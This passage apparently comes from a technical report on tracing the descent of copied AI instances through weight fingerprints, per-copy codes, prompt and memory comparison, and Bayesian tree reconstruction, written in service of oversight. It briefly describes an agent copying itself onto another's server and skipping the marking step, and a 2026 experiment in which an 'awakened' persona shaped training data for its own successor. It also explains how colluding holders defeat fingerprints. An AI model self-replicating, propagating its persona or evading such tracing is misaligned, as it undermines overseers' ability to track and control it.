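An owner who expects a model to be copied can make the later test much more certain by planting fingerprints in it beforehand. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes fingerprints that each pair a secret prompt, called the key, with a response.

1. The owner generates a key of 16 tokens that reads like an ordinary request.
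2. The owner looks up how likely the original model thinks each possible next token is, skips the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and secretly picks one of the next three at random. The result is a sensible but uncommon answer.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model to give that answer. Mixing in ordinary text and pulling the weights back towards their original values limits the damage to its other abilities.
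4. To test an unknown model, the owner sends the keys and counts the planted responses.

Because the owner picks each response at random from *k* options, an unrelated model has at most a 1/*k* chance of matching it. If the owner plants *M* pairs and claims a model when more than *m* responses match, the probability of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With three options, 100 pairs and a threshold of 60 matches, this limit is less than one in a million. With ten pairs and a threshold of six, it is 24%, so the same 60% match rate is very weak evidence.

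Owners also need many pairs because each test reveals the keys it uses, and whoever runs the model can then block them. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. When they planted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, more than 60% of the pairs still worked.

### What survives fine-tuning and merging

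Four papers from 2026 try to make planted fingerprints more robust, harder to notice or more efficient. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than 300 stories about two invented families. An investigator gives the unknown model the first half of a story and measures how closely its continuation matches the second half. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plants a response that requires two cues at once, such as Shakespearean English and a particular choice of word. Only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered it by accident.

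Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, built a generator that turns a written description of a key and response into a small change to a model's weights. Once trained, the generator produces each new fingerprint in a single step. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, presented SimPrint, which spreads a 64-bit identity over 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers.

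| Method | What the percentages measure | After fine-tuning | After merging with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGuard | How well the scores separate planted stories from other texts (50% is chance) | 62–100% | Near 100%, on one model |
| DNF, Shakespearean version | Share of keys that work | 62–91% | 87–100% in an equal mix, 0–100% if the marked model contributes 30% |
| Prompt2Fingerprint | Share of fingerprints that pass a significance test | Nearly 100% for most models | No test in the main experiments |
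| SimPrint | Whether the whole identity is recoverable | 100% | 100%, even if the marked model contributes 20% |

SimPrint's advantage comes from an error-correcting code like those that let a scratched disc play. The 192 answers form 24 groups of eight bits, of which eight groups' worth of data is the identity and the rest is redundancy. A reader can recover the identity as long as

2*e* + *r* ≤ 16

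where *e* is the number of wrong groups and *r* the number of unreadable ones. In one test, 90.6% of the individual answers were right but recovery still failed, because the roughly 18 wrong answers had spoiled too many groups. About half of the questions call for an answer that the original model would not give. An unmarked model therefore gets far too many wrong for the code to accept it, and in the experiments none passed.

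Hong and colleagues also recovered the identity under six different system prompts and after rewording the questions. This matters for agents, which always run with added instructions. The owner must register the secret list that converts answers into bits before releasing the model, because anyone who chose the list afterwards could read any identity out of any model.

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even results for the same method vary widely between papers. Three of the four papers compare their own method with Instructional Fingerprinting, a 2024 method that trains a model to give a fixed response to unusual prompts.

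| Paper | Model | Instructional Fingerprinting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *KinGuard* | LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B | 0% |
| *KinGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5–87.5% |
| *DNF* | Mistral-7B | 100% |
| *From Bits to Beliefs* | Llama3-8B | 70–80% |
| *From Bits to Beliefs* | Qwen3-8B and Llama3.2-3B | 0% |

The two results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 are the hardest to reconcile, since *KinGuard* and *DNF* share a first author, Zhenhua Xu, and both teams fine-tuned the model on datasets called Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly. Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of training. The *DNF* team used 5,000 examples from each of its two datasets, while the *KinGuard* team used up to 52,000. The teams may also have planted the older fingerprint in different ways. Until someone repeats these tests under the same conditions, an owner should measure how well the fingerprint survives in their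 own model, with the kind of fine-tuning a thief is likely to use.

A fingerprint that survives is also of little use if the harness filters out its keys. The prompts for Instructional Fingerprinting look so unnatural that a simple filter can catch them. In the *KinGuard* tests, their perplexity under Llama 3, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, was about 70 times that of the family stories.

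### Giving each copy its own code

A planted fingerprint passes unchanged to every child that receives the weights. If a laboratory plants one in A, then B, C, D, E and F all give the same secret answer, and so does any stolen copy. The answer shows that an instance belongs to A's family, but not which member it is. If the laboratory plants another fingerprint in B before B starts D and E, the new fingerprint distinguishes B, D and E from A, C and F. To tell all six apart, someone has to plant a new fingerprint each time an instance is copied.

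Prompt2Fingerprint makes this practical, since Chen and colleagues designed it for companies that give a separately marked model to each of hundreds or thousands of customers. In a laboratory, the launcher could run the generator whenever it starts a child. An agent that copies itself onto someone else's server would skip this step, and its children would carry the last code that the launcher planted.

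A unique code identifies a copy but not its parent. The laboratory could store each code in the spawn record, or leave the parent's code in place and add the child's. In the second case, D would respond to the keys for A, B and D, which gives its whole line of descent. The four 2026 papers don't test codes that build up over generations. Adding each new code also changes the weights again, which might weaken the older codes.

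These codes can also affect a model's performance. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model's average score on three benchmarks changed by −2.5 to +6.4 points, and one reading test score rose by as much as 21 points. In a study of inheritance, the laboratory would be adding a difference between parent and child that was not due to inheritance. A marker in a file that the model never sees avoids this problem, but nobody can read it by questioning the model.

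### When holders combine their copies

Separate codes also create a weakness that a shared fingerprint doesn't have. Someone with two copies can send both the same question and suppress any answer on which they differ, or average their weights into a new model. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, tested averaging on image classifiers that carried 20 different sets of marks. The average of two copies classified images about as well as the originals, but most of its marks stopped working.

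Nasery and colleagues defend against this by giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies. Suppose there are 2,048 copies and 2,048 fingerprints, and each copy has a 24.3% chance of receiving each fingerprint. A copy then carries about 498 fingerprints and shares about 121 of them with any other copy. The investigator tests the suspect model for all 2,048 fingerprints and, whenever one appears, gives a point to every copy that carries it. If the suspect is a single copy, it scores about 498 and the others about 121, so it is easy to identify.

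Suppose three holders suppress every answer on which their copies differ. About 29 fingerprints are common to all three copies, and the holders can't recognise these because the copies agree. Each of the three copies scores about 29, while an innocent copy scores about 7. In simulations with three colluding holders, this scoring method identified at least one of them almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints. The method may not identify all of them, and it assumes that the holders give the common answer whenever their copies agree. If the holders also fine-tuned their copies, they could remove some of the 29. Nasery and colleagues leave this combined attack for later work.

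Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use *Tardos codes*, which Gábor Tardos devised for tracing a leaked copy back to the people who received it. They give all copies the same test questions but assign each copy its own secret answers. When the suspect model gives an answer assigned to a fraction *p* of copies, each of those copies gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points and every other copy loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An answer assigned to 10% of copies adds 3 points to each of them, while one assigned to half of them adds 1. The investigator accuses a copy's holder only if that copy's total passes a threshold that keeps the chance of a false accusation below a chosen limit.

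According to *ZK-Trace* (2026), the length of a Tardos code must grow with the square of the number of colluders, so guarding against four takes about four times as many questions as guarding against two. Nasery and colleagues prove a requirement for their own scheme that grows much faster. They argue that this rarely matters, because answering through several copies at once multiplies the computation needed. However, colluders can avoid the extra computation by averaging the copies' weights into a single model.

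The theory behind Tardos codes assumes that a combined model gives an answer that at least one of its sources would have given. Averaged neural networks often give an answer that none of their sources would have given. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore train the marks to still work after averaging, and report that this succeeds for several kinds of image classifier, but they did not test language models. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that the fingerprints available for image generators may hold too few bits for a tracing code. It instead proposes marking the copies so that any combination of them stops working.

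In a lineage, a model averaged from two copies has two parents. A code that survives averaging could therefore help place the model in the family network, although the guarantee covers finding only one parent.

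## Tracing descent through prompts, memory and code

Many instances run the same unmodified weights, so weight tests and planted fingerprints can't tell them apart. Often the only evidence of their descent is in their prompts, notes and harness code, which can differ because an instance may edit these files while it runs and then pass them to its children. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes one such system, soul.py, which keeps an agent's personality and values in one text file and a log of its conversations in another. A new agent started from those files inherits whatever the old one wrote there.

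### From files to a tree

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Collect every instance's prompt, memory, settings and harness code, along with any backups and older versions.
2. Make working copies and remove differences that arise automatically, such as line endings, machine names and time stamps. Keep the originals, because a date may later show which version came first.
3. Line up the matching passages. Moved paragraphs need separate treatment, since software that expects the same order everywhere will report them as deletions and insertions.
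4. List every place where the texts differ, with each instance's wording.
5. Decide which wording in each place is the original. A public template or a dated early copy often settles this.
6. Group the instances that share a change from the original. Small groups inside larger ones form the branches of the tree.
7. Look for changes that contradict the groups, because these may be coincidences or borrowings.

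The sixth step follows a rule that scholars use to work out how manuscripts descend from one another. If two manuscripts share a mistake that scribes are unlikely to make independently, both probably descend from the manuscript where it first appeared. Shared correct text isn't evidence of a special relationship, since any faithful copy would have it.

The rule works for harness code too, but a shared misspelling in a comment is better evidence of common descent than a shared bug fix, because two instances are more likely to arrive at the same fix independently. Software updates also add identical lines to unrelated branches, so the investigator should first exclude any line that appears in a public release.

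### Four system prompts

Suppose an agent framework comes with this default prompt: "You are a careful research assistant. Check every source before you cite it. Keep your notes in one file. Ask before you delete anything." An investigator finds four instances.

| Instance | Prompt |
|---|---|
| P | The default, unchanged |
| Q | You are a careful research assistant. Check every source before you cite it. Keep your notes in one file called heron. Ask before you delete or move anything. |
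| R | You are a careful research assistant. Check every source twice, like a tailor, before you cite it. Keep your notes in one file called heron. Ask before you delete anything. |
| S | You are a helper for chemists. Check every source twice, like a tailor, before you cite it. Write your notes in one file called heron. Never delete anything. |

The texts differ in five places. A dash means that the instance has the default wording.

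| Place | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | – | – | – | helper for chemists |
| Checking sources | – | – | twice, like a tailor | twice, like a tailor |
| Verb for notes | – | – | – | Write |
| Name of notes file | – | heron | heron | heron |
| Deleting | – | or move | – | Never |

Q, R and S share one change from the default wording, "heron", and R and S also share "like a tailor". A tree that groups Q, R and S, with R and S closest together, needs six changes to explain the four prompts. Any tree that separates S from the other three needs at least eight, because "heron" and "like a tailor" would each have to appear twice, or appear once and then disappear from a line. Overall similarity would still separate S, since R matches P and Q in three places each but S in only two. However, everything R shares with P is default wording.

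Neighbour joining would also pair R with S, but it uses only distances, so it gives an ordinary edit such as "Write" for "Keep" the same weight as the tailor.

The groups don't fully determine the lineage. S has every change that R has, so R could be S's parent or a sibling that kept their parent's prompt unchanged. Q is unlikely to be R's parent, because R would have had to delete "or move" from Q's prompt. P may not belong to the family, because anyone who installs the framework gets the same prompt.

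### Thirty-three chain letters

Researchers have tried this kind of reconstruction on chain letters, which promise good luck to people who copy them and threaten those who don't. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) studied 33 versions of one letter, each about 2,000 characters long, collected between 1980 and 1995. Most were photocopies of typed pages, and the researchers think people retyped a letter only when it became hard to read, which added a batch of new errors. Agents that copy their files exactly for several generations and then edit them would leave a similar pattern.

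Standard alignment software failed on two letters whose sentences were in a different order. With those left out, it wrongly grouped three letters that were merely short and so had few differences to count. Bennett and colleagues therefore measured how much smaller two letters became when a program compressed them together:

relatedness = (*C*(*x*) + *C*(*y*) − *C*(*xy*)) / *C*(*xy*)

Here *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*) are the compressed sizes of the two letters, and *C*(*xy*) is the size of the pair compressed as one file. If each letter compresses to 600 bytes alone and the pair compresses to 800, their relatedness is (1,200 − 800) / 800, or 50%. Unrelated texts score close to 0% and identical ones 100%.

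Software turned these scores into a tree, and the researchers chose its root by hand, near one of the oldest dated letters. Letters that shared a distinctive change in wording nearly always sat together in the tree, but L28 was an exception. The others in its group promised an air force officer $470,000 or $470, while L28 had $70,000 and a "Gen. Welch", both typical of older letters. Bennett and colleagues concluded that somebody had combined two letters when writing L28 or a close relative, L21.

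The blog post *Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019) objects that compression measures every kind of similarity, including wording kept from the original letter, so nobody can tell whether the tree shows descent. When its author redrew the same scores as a network, a few groups were clear, but the network as a whole was not very tree-like. This is a fair criticism of the method. However, Bennett and colleagues afterwards marked distinctive changes on the tree, which provide separate evidence for several of its branches.

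A larger collection of letters casts doubt on one of Bennett and colleagues' conclusions. Some letters carried a title about kissing someone you love, and others the title "With love all things are possible". Bennett and colleagues judged the "Love" title older, partly because the sums of money in the letters would then have changed in fewer steps. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998, revised several times since) draws on more than 900 dated letters. Three from early 1983 have no title but otherwise nearly match the first "Love" and "Kiss" letters, which date from June and October of that year. VanArsdale thinks it most likely that people added the two titles separately to untitled letters, but considers some other histories about as likely. When an intermediate version is undiscovered, two versions that descend from it separately can look as if one was copied from the other.

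VanArsdale applies the shared-change rule directly, with tables much like the one for P, Q, R and S. The method can also show that a letter has lost text. By 1980, all the collected letters of this type ended with a postscript containing the words "It works" or similar. A letter from January 1982 lacked those words, as the older letters did, but it had three other changes that had first appeared along with the postscript. VanArsdale concluded that an ancestor of this letter had the full postscript and that somebody later cut part of it.

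VanArsdale notes in *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* that more than 170 letters of this type are available as test data for other methods. Researchers can use them to detect when a method puts descendants before their ancestors, but can't use them to score its accuracy because nobody knows the true tree.

### A petition that listed its own ancestors

Email petitions leave a much clearer trail. Each signer adds a name to the end of the list and forwards the letter, so the list works like an inherited marker. In *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008) searched public mailing-list archives and found 637 different copies of a petition against the Iraq war. They linked each name to the next, producing a graph of 19,302 names and 19,784 links.

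A tree with that many names has 19,301 links, so 483 had to be removed. The extra links arose because people had tampered with the lists. Some had replaced names with those of politicians, others had dropped or repeated blocks of names, and one copy mixed the endings of two others. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg weighted each link by the number of copies that contained it and kept the tree with the highest total weight. They then removed names that no longer lay on a path to someone who had posted a copy, which left 18,119 names.

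The tree was long and thin. Half of the signers were 288 or more steps from the first, and 94% had exactly one child. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg suggested the shape arose because people answer email at different times and often reply to the whole group, which puts friends one after another in a single long list. Simulations with these two habits produced similar trees.

Golub and Jackson (2010) showed that a simpler process could also produce them, once they allowed for two biases: only some people post their copy, and researchers notice only petitions that leave a large visible tree. Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell, in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, then proved that the first bias is enough in any large tree with a limit on the number of children per member. As the share of people who post falls towards zero, nearly everyone in the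 visible tree appears to have one child, because their other children are missing when neither those children nor their descendants posted a copy.

The same paper estimates how many signers were missing. Of the 18,119 names, 557 were at the ends of branches, and these are visible only because those people posted. They must be left out when estimating how often people post. Among the other 17,562, 63 had also posted, or 0.36%. In total 620 people had posted, so

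*N* ≈ 620 / (63 / 17,562) ≈ 173,000

The visible tree therefore held only about a tenth of the signers. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that this petition is at the limit of what their method can handle. An investigator with a few seized AI instances and their full ancestor lists could do the same calculation, provided that every instance was equally likely to be seized. Without that calculation, the investigator might see a long thin tree and wrongly conclude that each instance had started only one other.

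### Rewriting and coincidence

A language model told to improve a prompt can change nearly every word, whereas a person retyping a letter usually changes a few. R's prompt might become: "Support research work. Verify citations carefully. Log findings in heron. Get confirmation before removing data." The file name still places it with Q, R and S, but the link to S through the tailor is gone. Memory files lose evidence in the same way when an agent condenses its notes to save space, and Menon points out that no later search can recover what a summary left out.

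File names, addresses and account names probably survive rewriting better than ordinary phrases, because the agent may stop working without them. This could be tested directly on a set of 1,751 evolved prompts with known parents. In an investigation, the best protection against losing this evidence is a backup from before the rewrite.

A model that rewrites prompts can also make unrelated ones look alike, since it tends to reuse the same stock phrases. Even with chain letters, people sometimes made the same change independently. Bennett and colleagues treated the words "St. Jude" as the mark of one branch, but VanArsdale found that people had added them separately to a few other letters and considers them unreliable evidence on their own.

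When two AI instances share a phrase in their prompts, an investigator can estimate the chance that they acquired it independently. The investigator gives the original prompt to the model that probably edited it, with a similar instruction, and repeats this a thousand times. If 200 of the results contain the phrase, an unrelated line has roughly a one in five chance of acquiring it, so the match is weak evidence of shared descent. If none do, the match is much stronger evidence. The test depends on guessing the right model and instruction, and it can't rule out that both instances copied the phrase from a third.

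### Inheriting and borrowing

An instance can take text from another that is not its parent. Chain letters were often combined in this way. VanArsdale identified at least five occasions when somebody moved the "Kiss" or "Love" title from one line of letters to the other, and 15 of the 28 letters collected from 1996 and 1997 descended from such combinations. AI agents can borrow text even more easily. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that store past questions and answers in a central collection so that agents can use what others have learned. The Toronto worm's common store had a similar effect.

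*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a research environment with both inheritance and borrowing. Six agents at a time run experiments and publish papers in a shared archive. When one leaves, a new agent running the same model takes its place and can join an existing lineage. For example, an agent that follows Noesis II becomes Noesis III and receives the private notes of Noesis I and II. The departing agent can also write its successor's role description.

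Time in Station passes in *ticks*, and every agent takes one turn per tick. For its first 20 ticks, a new agent can read its own lineage's records but can't read the shared archive or communicate with other agents. After that, it can use the archive, a public forum and private mail. So only ideas that first appear after those 20 ticks could have come directly from another lineage.

This doesn't prove that the idea in tick 10 was inherited, since it might come from the model itself or from the instructions that all agents receive. New agents in Station can also found their own lineages without inherited notes, which makes them a good comparison. If successors running Claude Opus 4.8 often have the idea in their first 20 ticks and founders running the same model don't, the notes or the role description probably account for it. Even then, an earlier member of the lineage may have borrowed the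 idea from the archive before writing it down. Du and Chung used Station to study scientific discovery and did not make this comparison, but others could make it using the full agent dialogues they published.

Station's rules also create shared text unrelated to descent. A supervising agent requires every research proposal to include a fixed sentence of commitment, and tells agents to copy the approved proposal into their standing prompt. Each agent must also review its work every 50 ticks, and GPT-5.5 writes every review, whichever model the agent normally uses. An investigator who didn't know this could mistake the shared sentence, or advice in GPT-5.5's style, for evidence of common descent.

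Outside such an environment, the most useful evidence is a copy of each child's files from the moment it started. This copy distinguishes text that came with the start-up files from text that came later from somewhere else. Without it, the investigator has to look for contradictions. Suppose a fifth prompt, T, contains "heron", "like a tailor" and "or move". The phrase "like a tailor" groups T with R and S, but "or move" links it to Q. "Or move" is so ordinary that it may have been added to T independently. If T and Q shared a whole unusual paragraph instead, borrowing would be more likely, and the diagram would need a second arrow to T for that paragraph.

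### A persona moved to other weights

The persona that directed its own transfer to other models in the 2026 experiment came from a Reddit prompt that told a model it was "awakened". The experimenters first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations to create a parent model that strongly supported this identity. The persona and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discussed what a successor should preserve. Sonnet turned the discussion into a specification, including ten essential behaviours and 16 vocabulary terms, and wrote the user's side of 50 new conversations to match. The parent wrote the replies. Fine-tuning on these conversations produced two children, one from an ordinary GPT-4o and one from Llama-3.3-70B.

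The experimenters measured the result in two ways. First, they had each model, without the persona's prompt, rate seven identity descriptions from −2 to +2. The preference score is the rating for the awakened identity minus the average of the other six. Second, they asked the parent to pick its own answer from each of 50 pairs, in which the other answer came from another model with the same persona prompt. A score near 50% means it couldn't tell them apart.

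| Model | Preference score, without the prompt | How often the parent picked its own answer over this model's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −1.08 | 22% |
| The parent | +0.88 | 52% |
| GPT-4o child | +1.38 | 58% |
| Ordinary Llama | +0.25 | – |
| Llama child | +0.42 | 52% |

The preference scores are good evidence that the GPT-4o child acquired the identity through training, but the change in Llama was small. The recognition test is harder to interpret because the prompt supplied much of the persona. The parent usually mistook the answers of an ordinary GPT-4o with the prompt for its own, and there is no result for an ordinary Llama with the prompt for comparison with the Llama child. When the GPT-4o child answered without the prompt, the parent identified its own answer 98% of the time. With only 50 pairs, a score of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%.

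The researchers tested only one persona. They had prepared its parent in advance, and they supplied the helper and the fine-tuning services. The experiment shows that a persona can direct the choice of training material for a successor, but it does not show that a persona could arrange the whole process alone.

Weight fingerprints would miss this descent even between the two GPT-4o models. The child started from an ordinary GPT-4o, not from the parent's modified weights, so a comparison would make them look like siblings. The training conversations or the fine-tuning service's records would be better evidence because they would connect both children to the parent. The persona's vocabulary is weaker evidence because its original prompt was public and anyone could have given it to another model, so an investigator would need to find wording that first appeared in the 50 conversations.

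## Combining the evidence into one tree and checking it

An investigator rarely has the same kind of evidence for every instance in a family. A log may cover some, markers may connect others, and a few may have left only a prompt. To build one tree, the investigator rules out impossible parents, weighs the other evidence for each child, and then fits all the children together. Epidemiologists do something similar when they work out who infected whom in an outbreak. *Methods Combining Genomic and Epidemiological Data in the Reconstruction of Transmission Trees* (Duault, Durand and Canini, 2022) identifies 22 methods for doing this.

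### Ruling out impossible parents

Two constraints rule out many candidate parents. A child can't start before its parent, and the parent must have had some way to reach the child's machine, whether directly, through another machine or through shared storage. Start times should rule out a candidate only if it appears to have started after the child by more than any plausible clock error.

Suppose the spawn records for the family of A to F are gone and a seventh instance, G, turns up on another server. D, E and F started after G, according to their machines' records, and C ran on a machine with no route to that server. G's parent was therefore A, B or an instance that nobody has found.

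Different weights don't rule out a parent, because an instance can start a child on another model. A missing connection record doesn't either, since the connection may have gone unrecorded. *Bayesian inference of transmission chains* (Campbell, Cori and colleagues, 2019) shows how treating incomplete records as rules can distort a reconstruction. The study reconstructed the start of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore from symptom dates, virus genomes and six reported contacts among 13 patients. When every reported contact had to be a transmission, the software made one patient the source of another whose virus differed by ten mutations. That link got no support once the contacts were treated as strong evidence instead, and the reconstruction fitted the data far better.

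### Choosing between the remaining candidates

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each remaining candidate:

P(candidate is the parent, given the evidence) = prior × likelihood / (sum of prior × likelihood over all candidates)

The *prior* is the candidate's probability of being the parent before the investigator considers this evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were the parent. Here the evidence is an odd phrase in G's notes. A wrote the same phrase in its notes after starting B, so B's notes lack it.

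| Possible parent | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| An unseen instance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.42, so the probability that A is the parent is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. The prior of 0.2 for an unseen instance could come from a capture–recapture estimate that a fifth of the family is missing. Its likelihood is harder to set, because the unseen instance might be a child of A that inherited the phrase. Raising that likelihood to 0.5 lowers A's probability to 0.72 and raises the unseen instance's from 0.05 to 0.20, so the investigator should try several values.

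The likelihoods should come from families whose parents are known. A laboratory can count how often a parent's phrase reaches its children and how often it turns up in unrelated instances. The investigator then multiplies in the other evidence the same way, starting with any surviving log entries, followed by markers, weights and text. A signed spawn record that names A should have a very high likelihood under A, but its likelihood under B shouldn't be zero, because someone could have made the spawn request with stolen credentials.

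If nobody could measure something, such as the weights of a wiped instance, it should leave the probabilities unchanged. Evidence that the investigator looked for and didn't find should change them, by an amount that depends on how complete the records are. Campbell and colleagues' model of contacts between patients also works for connections between machines. Suppose that network logs record 60% of connections, that a parent always connects to its child's machine, and that 10% of unrelated pairs of machines connect too. A recorded connection is then 0.6 / 0.06 = 10 times as likely if the candidate is the parent. A missing record is 0.4 / 0.94, or about 0.43, times as likely, so it only roughly halves the odds that the candidate is the parent.

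Campbell and colleagues reconstructed simulated Ebola outbreaks to measure what each kind of evidence adds. The contact data for these outbreaks included an average of two irrelevant contacts per person.

| Evidence | Patients whose source the software identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Dates | 9% |
| Dates and complete genomes | 28% |
| Dates and 60% of contacts | 44% |
| Dates, complete genomes and 80% of contacts | 79% |

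The Ebola virus often passes from one patient to the next without mutating, so several patients can carry the same genome, much as many AI instances can share a weight file. In the SARS simulations, where the virus mutated faster, dates and genomes alone were enough to identify 70% of sources. When AI instances have identical weights, an investigator will probably learn more from network logs than from further analysis of the weight files.

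### Clues with a common source

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the clues are independent given the parent. Suppose the odd phrase also appears in G's prompt, and the investigator counts this as a second clue with the same likelihoods of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A's probability rises from 0.86 to 0.98. But if G's harness copies the first line of the notes into the prompt, the prompt adds no information and the correct figure is still 0.86, so the investigator would put the chance of error at 2% when it is 14%.

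The remedy is to estimate the probability of the second clue *given the first* under each candidate. If the harness always copies the line, that probability is 1 for every candidate, so the second clue leaves the candidates' probabilities unchanged. If the clues are only partly linked, it might be 0.9 under A and 0.6 under the others.

| How the two clues are related | A | B | Unseen instance |
|---|---|---|---|
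| The second always follows from the first | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Partly linked | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Independent | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Clues are often linked in this way. A launcher that mixes up two parents will put the same mistake in the spawn record and the marker. Matching weights and matching answers are nearly one clue, because the weights largely determine the answers. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in their model, which treats the genetic distances between pairs of patients as independent even though the pairs share parts of the same chain.

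### Fitting the whole family

Choosing the most probable parent for each child separately can produce a loop, in which G is the parent of H and H is the parent of G. A minimum directed spanning tree, with each link weighted by the negative logarithm of its probability, avoids this. However, it returns a single tree, even when another is almost as probable. Campbell and colleagues instead draw many trees in proportion to their probability and count how often each link appears.

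When the whole family is considered together, a clue about one link can also change others. In the Singapore outbreak, a reported contact suggested that one patient had infected another. For this to fit the dates, the first patient must have caught the virus earlier than the software had estimated, so that patient could also have infected a third. Clues would affect other links in the same way in a family of AI instances with uncertain start times.

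Even good data may fit several trees. Didelot, Gardy and Colijn (2014), in *Bayesian Inference of Infectious Disease Transmission from Whole-Genome Sequence Data*, found substantial uncertainty about who infected whom in simulated outbreaks, even when the pathogen mutated quickly, because a patient can carry several variants at once. A running instance poses a comparable problem because it keeps editing its notes. Its children may start from different versions, none of which matches the file an investigator later seizes.

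### Copies that can't be separated

If the evidence doesn't distinguish between exact copies, the tree should show them as an unresolved group. Some software splits such a group into arbitrary pairs, and Moreno and colleagues suggest doing this as a correction when reconstruction has merged separate splits. The arbitrary pairs can be useful for statistics about the tree's overall shape, but they aren't evidence of which copies are most closely related. The diagram should also distinguish an unresolved group from a parent that actually started many children.

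*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a program that compares model weights and has explicit rules for withholding an answer. The program names a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive. If two related candidates both pass but differ by no more than 0.03, it declares a tie. Bin Adil and Aamir chose strict rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relation. They also warn against relying on the exact probabilities, which they fitted to synthetic models and checked on only 13 real descendants.

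### Ancestors that nobody has found

An unseen ancestor belongs in the tree wherever the evidence requires one. Inherited markers can reveal one directly, as they did for B in the earlier example. Without markers, the share of the family that investigators have found gives a rough idea of how many generations are missing. In Campbell and colleagues' model, if that share is *π*, the probability that the nearest known ancestor is *κ* generations back is

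*π*(1 − *π*)^(*κ*−1)

With 80% of instances found, the formula gives 80% for the parent, 16% for the grandparent and 3% for the great-grandparent. It assumes that every instance is equally likely to be found, which is false if someone wipes the oldest machines first.

A family that is still growing is also missing its future descendants. *Genomic Infectious Disease Epidemiology in Partially Sampled and Ongoing Outbreaks* extends outbreak reconstruction to cases that have yet to occur. Likewise, an instance that started an hour ago may have no known children simply because it has had little time to make any.

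Leaving the true parent off the list of candidates can make the result misleading. Bin Adil and Aamir used their program to express AlphaMonarch-7B as a mixture of possible parents. The program assigned the entire share to the true parent when it was on the list. When the list included only more distant ancestors, one grandparent received a share of 0.44. The program did not classify the model as a merge, but anyone who looked only at the shares could have mistaken them for the proportions used in one.

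### Children with several parents

If a child is merged from two models, or given two instances' memories, its lineage needs to be drawn as a network rather than a tree. *Classes of Explicit Phylogenetic Networks and their Biological and Mathematical Significance (2021)* defines the kind of network that represents actual descent. It starts from one root, and every arrow points away from that root. Lines can split, as in a tree, but they can also join.

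Forcing such a family into a tree discards real parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting (2026)* keeps only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model to avoid counting the model several times. That is reasonable for counting common patterns, but an investigator who did the same could lose the line that leads to the founder.

For merged models, modelDNA estimates how much each parent contributed. If *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ … are the same samples from the candidates, the shares *α* should satisfy

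*y* ≈ *α*₀*x*₀ + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, with the shares adding up to 1

The candidates usually descend from one base model, so their weights are nearly identical and a direct fit is unstable. Because the shares add up to 1, the program can subtract *x*₀ from everything:

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ *α*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *α*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

This compares only the changes made by fine-tuning, which differ much more. Monarch-7B's makers had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

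A similarity score can't replace this calculation. When Horwitz and colleagues averaged two image models equally and fine-tuned the results, the merged models had an average similarity of 0.98 to one parent's family and 0.19 to the other's.

Adding a parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even if that parent is wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure how much the mixture reduces the error left by the best single parent. A sibling of one candidate, with no second parent, still shows a reduction of about 25%, so they require at least 30% before calling a model a merge. Monarch-7B reached only 22%, and the program labelled it ambiguous even though it had estimated each parent's share correctly.

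Tracking inherited memories requires a more detailed record than one link to each parent. *More Memory, Worse Agents (2026)* describes a scheme that gives each new memory entry a list of sources by combining the source lists of the entries used to create it. The list shows what the agent was exposed to, but doesn't prove that a particular source caused a later action.

Signs of several parents can also be false. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (Solís-Lemus, 2026) explains that biologists' tests for mixed ancestry can mistake the effects of an unsampled line for mixing, and that such lines can also cause the tests to miss real mixing. Current methods also can't determine which biological process caused a join, and some can't distinguish a join from errors in the data. In an AI family, two instances that share a paragraph may both have received it from a third instance that nobody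 has found. An investigator should look for a file transfer or a dated copy before adding a second parent to the tree.

### A blind test on a known family

A laboratory could test how well these methods work by using them to reconstruct families of AI instances whose true trees it has recorded.

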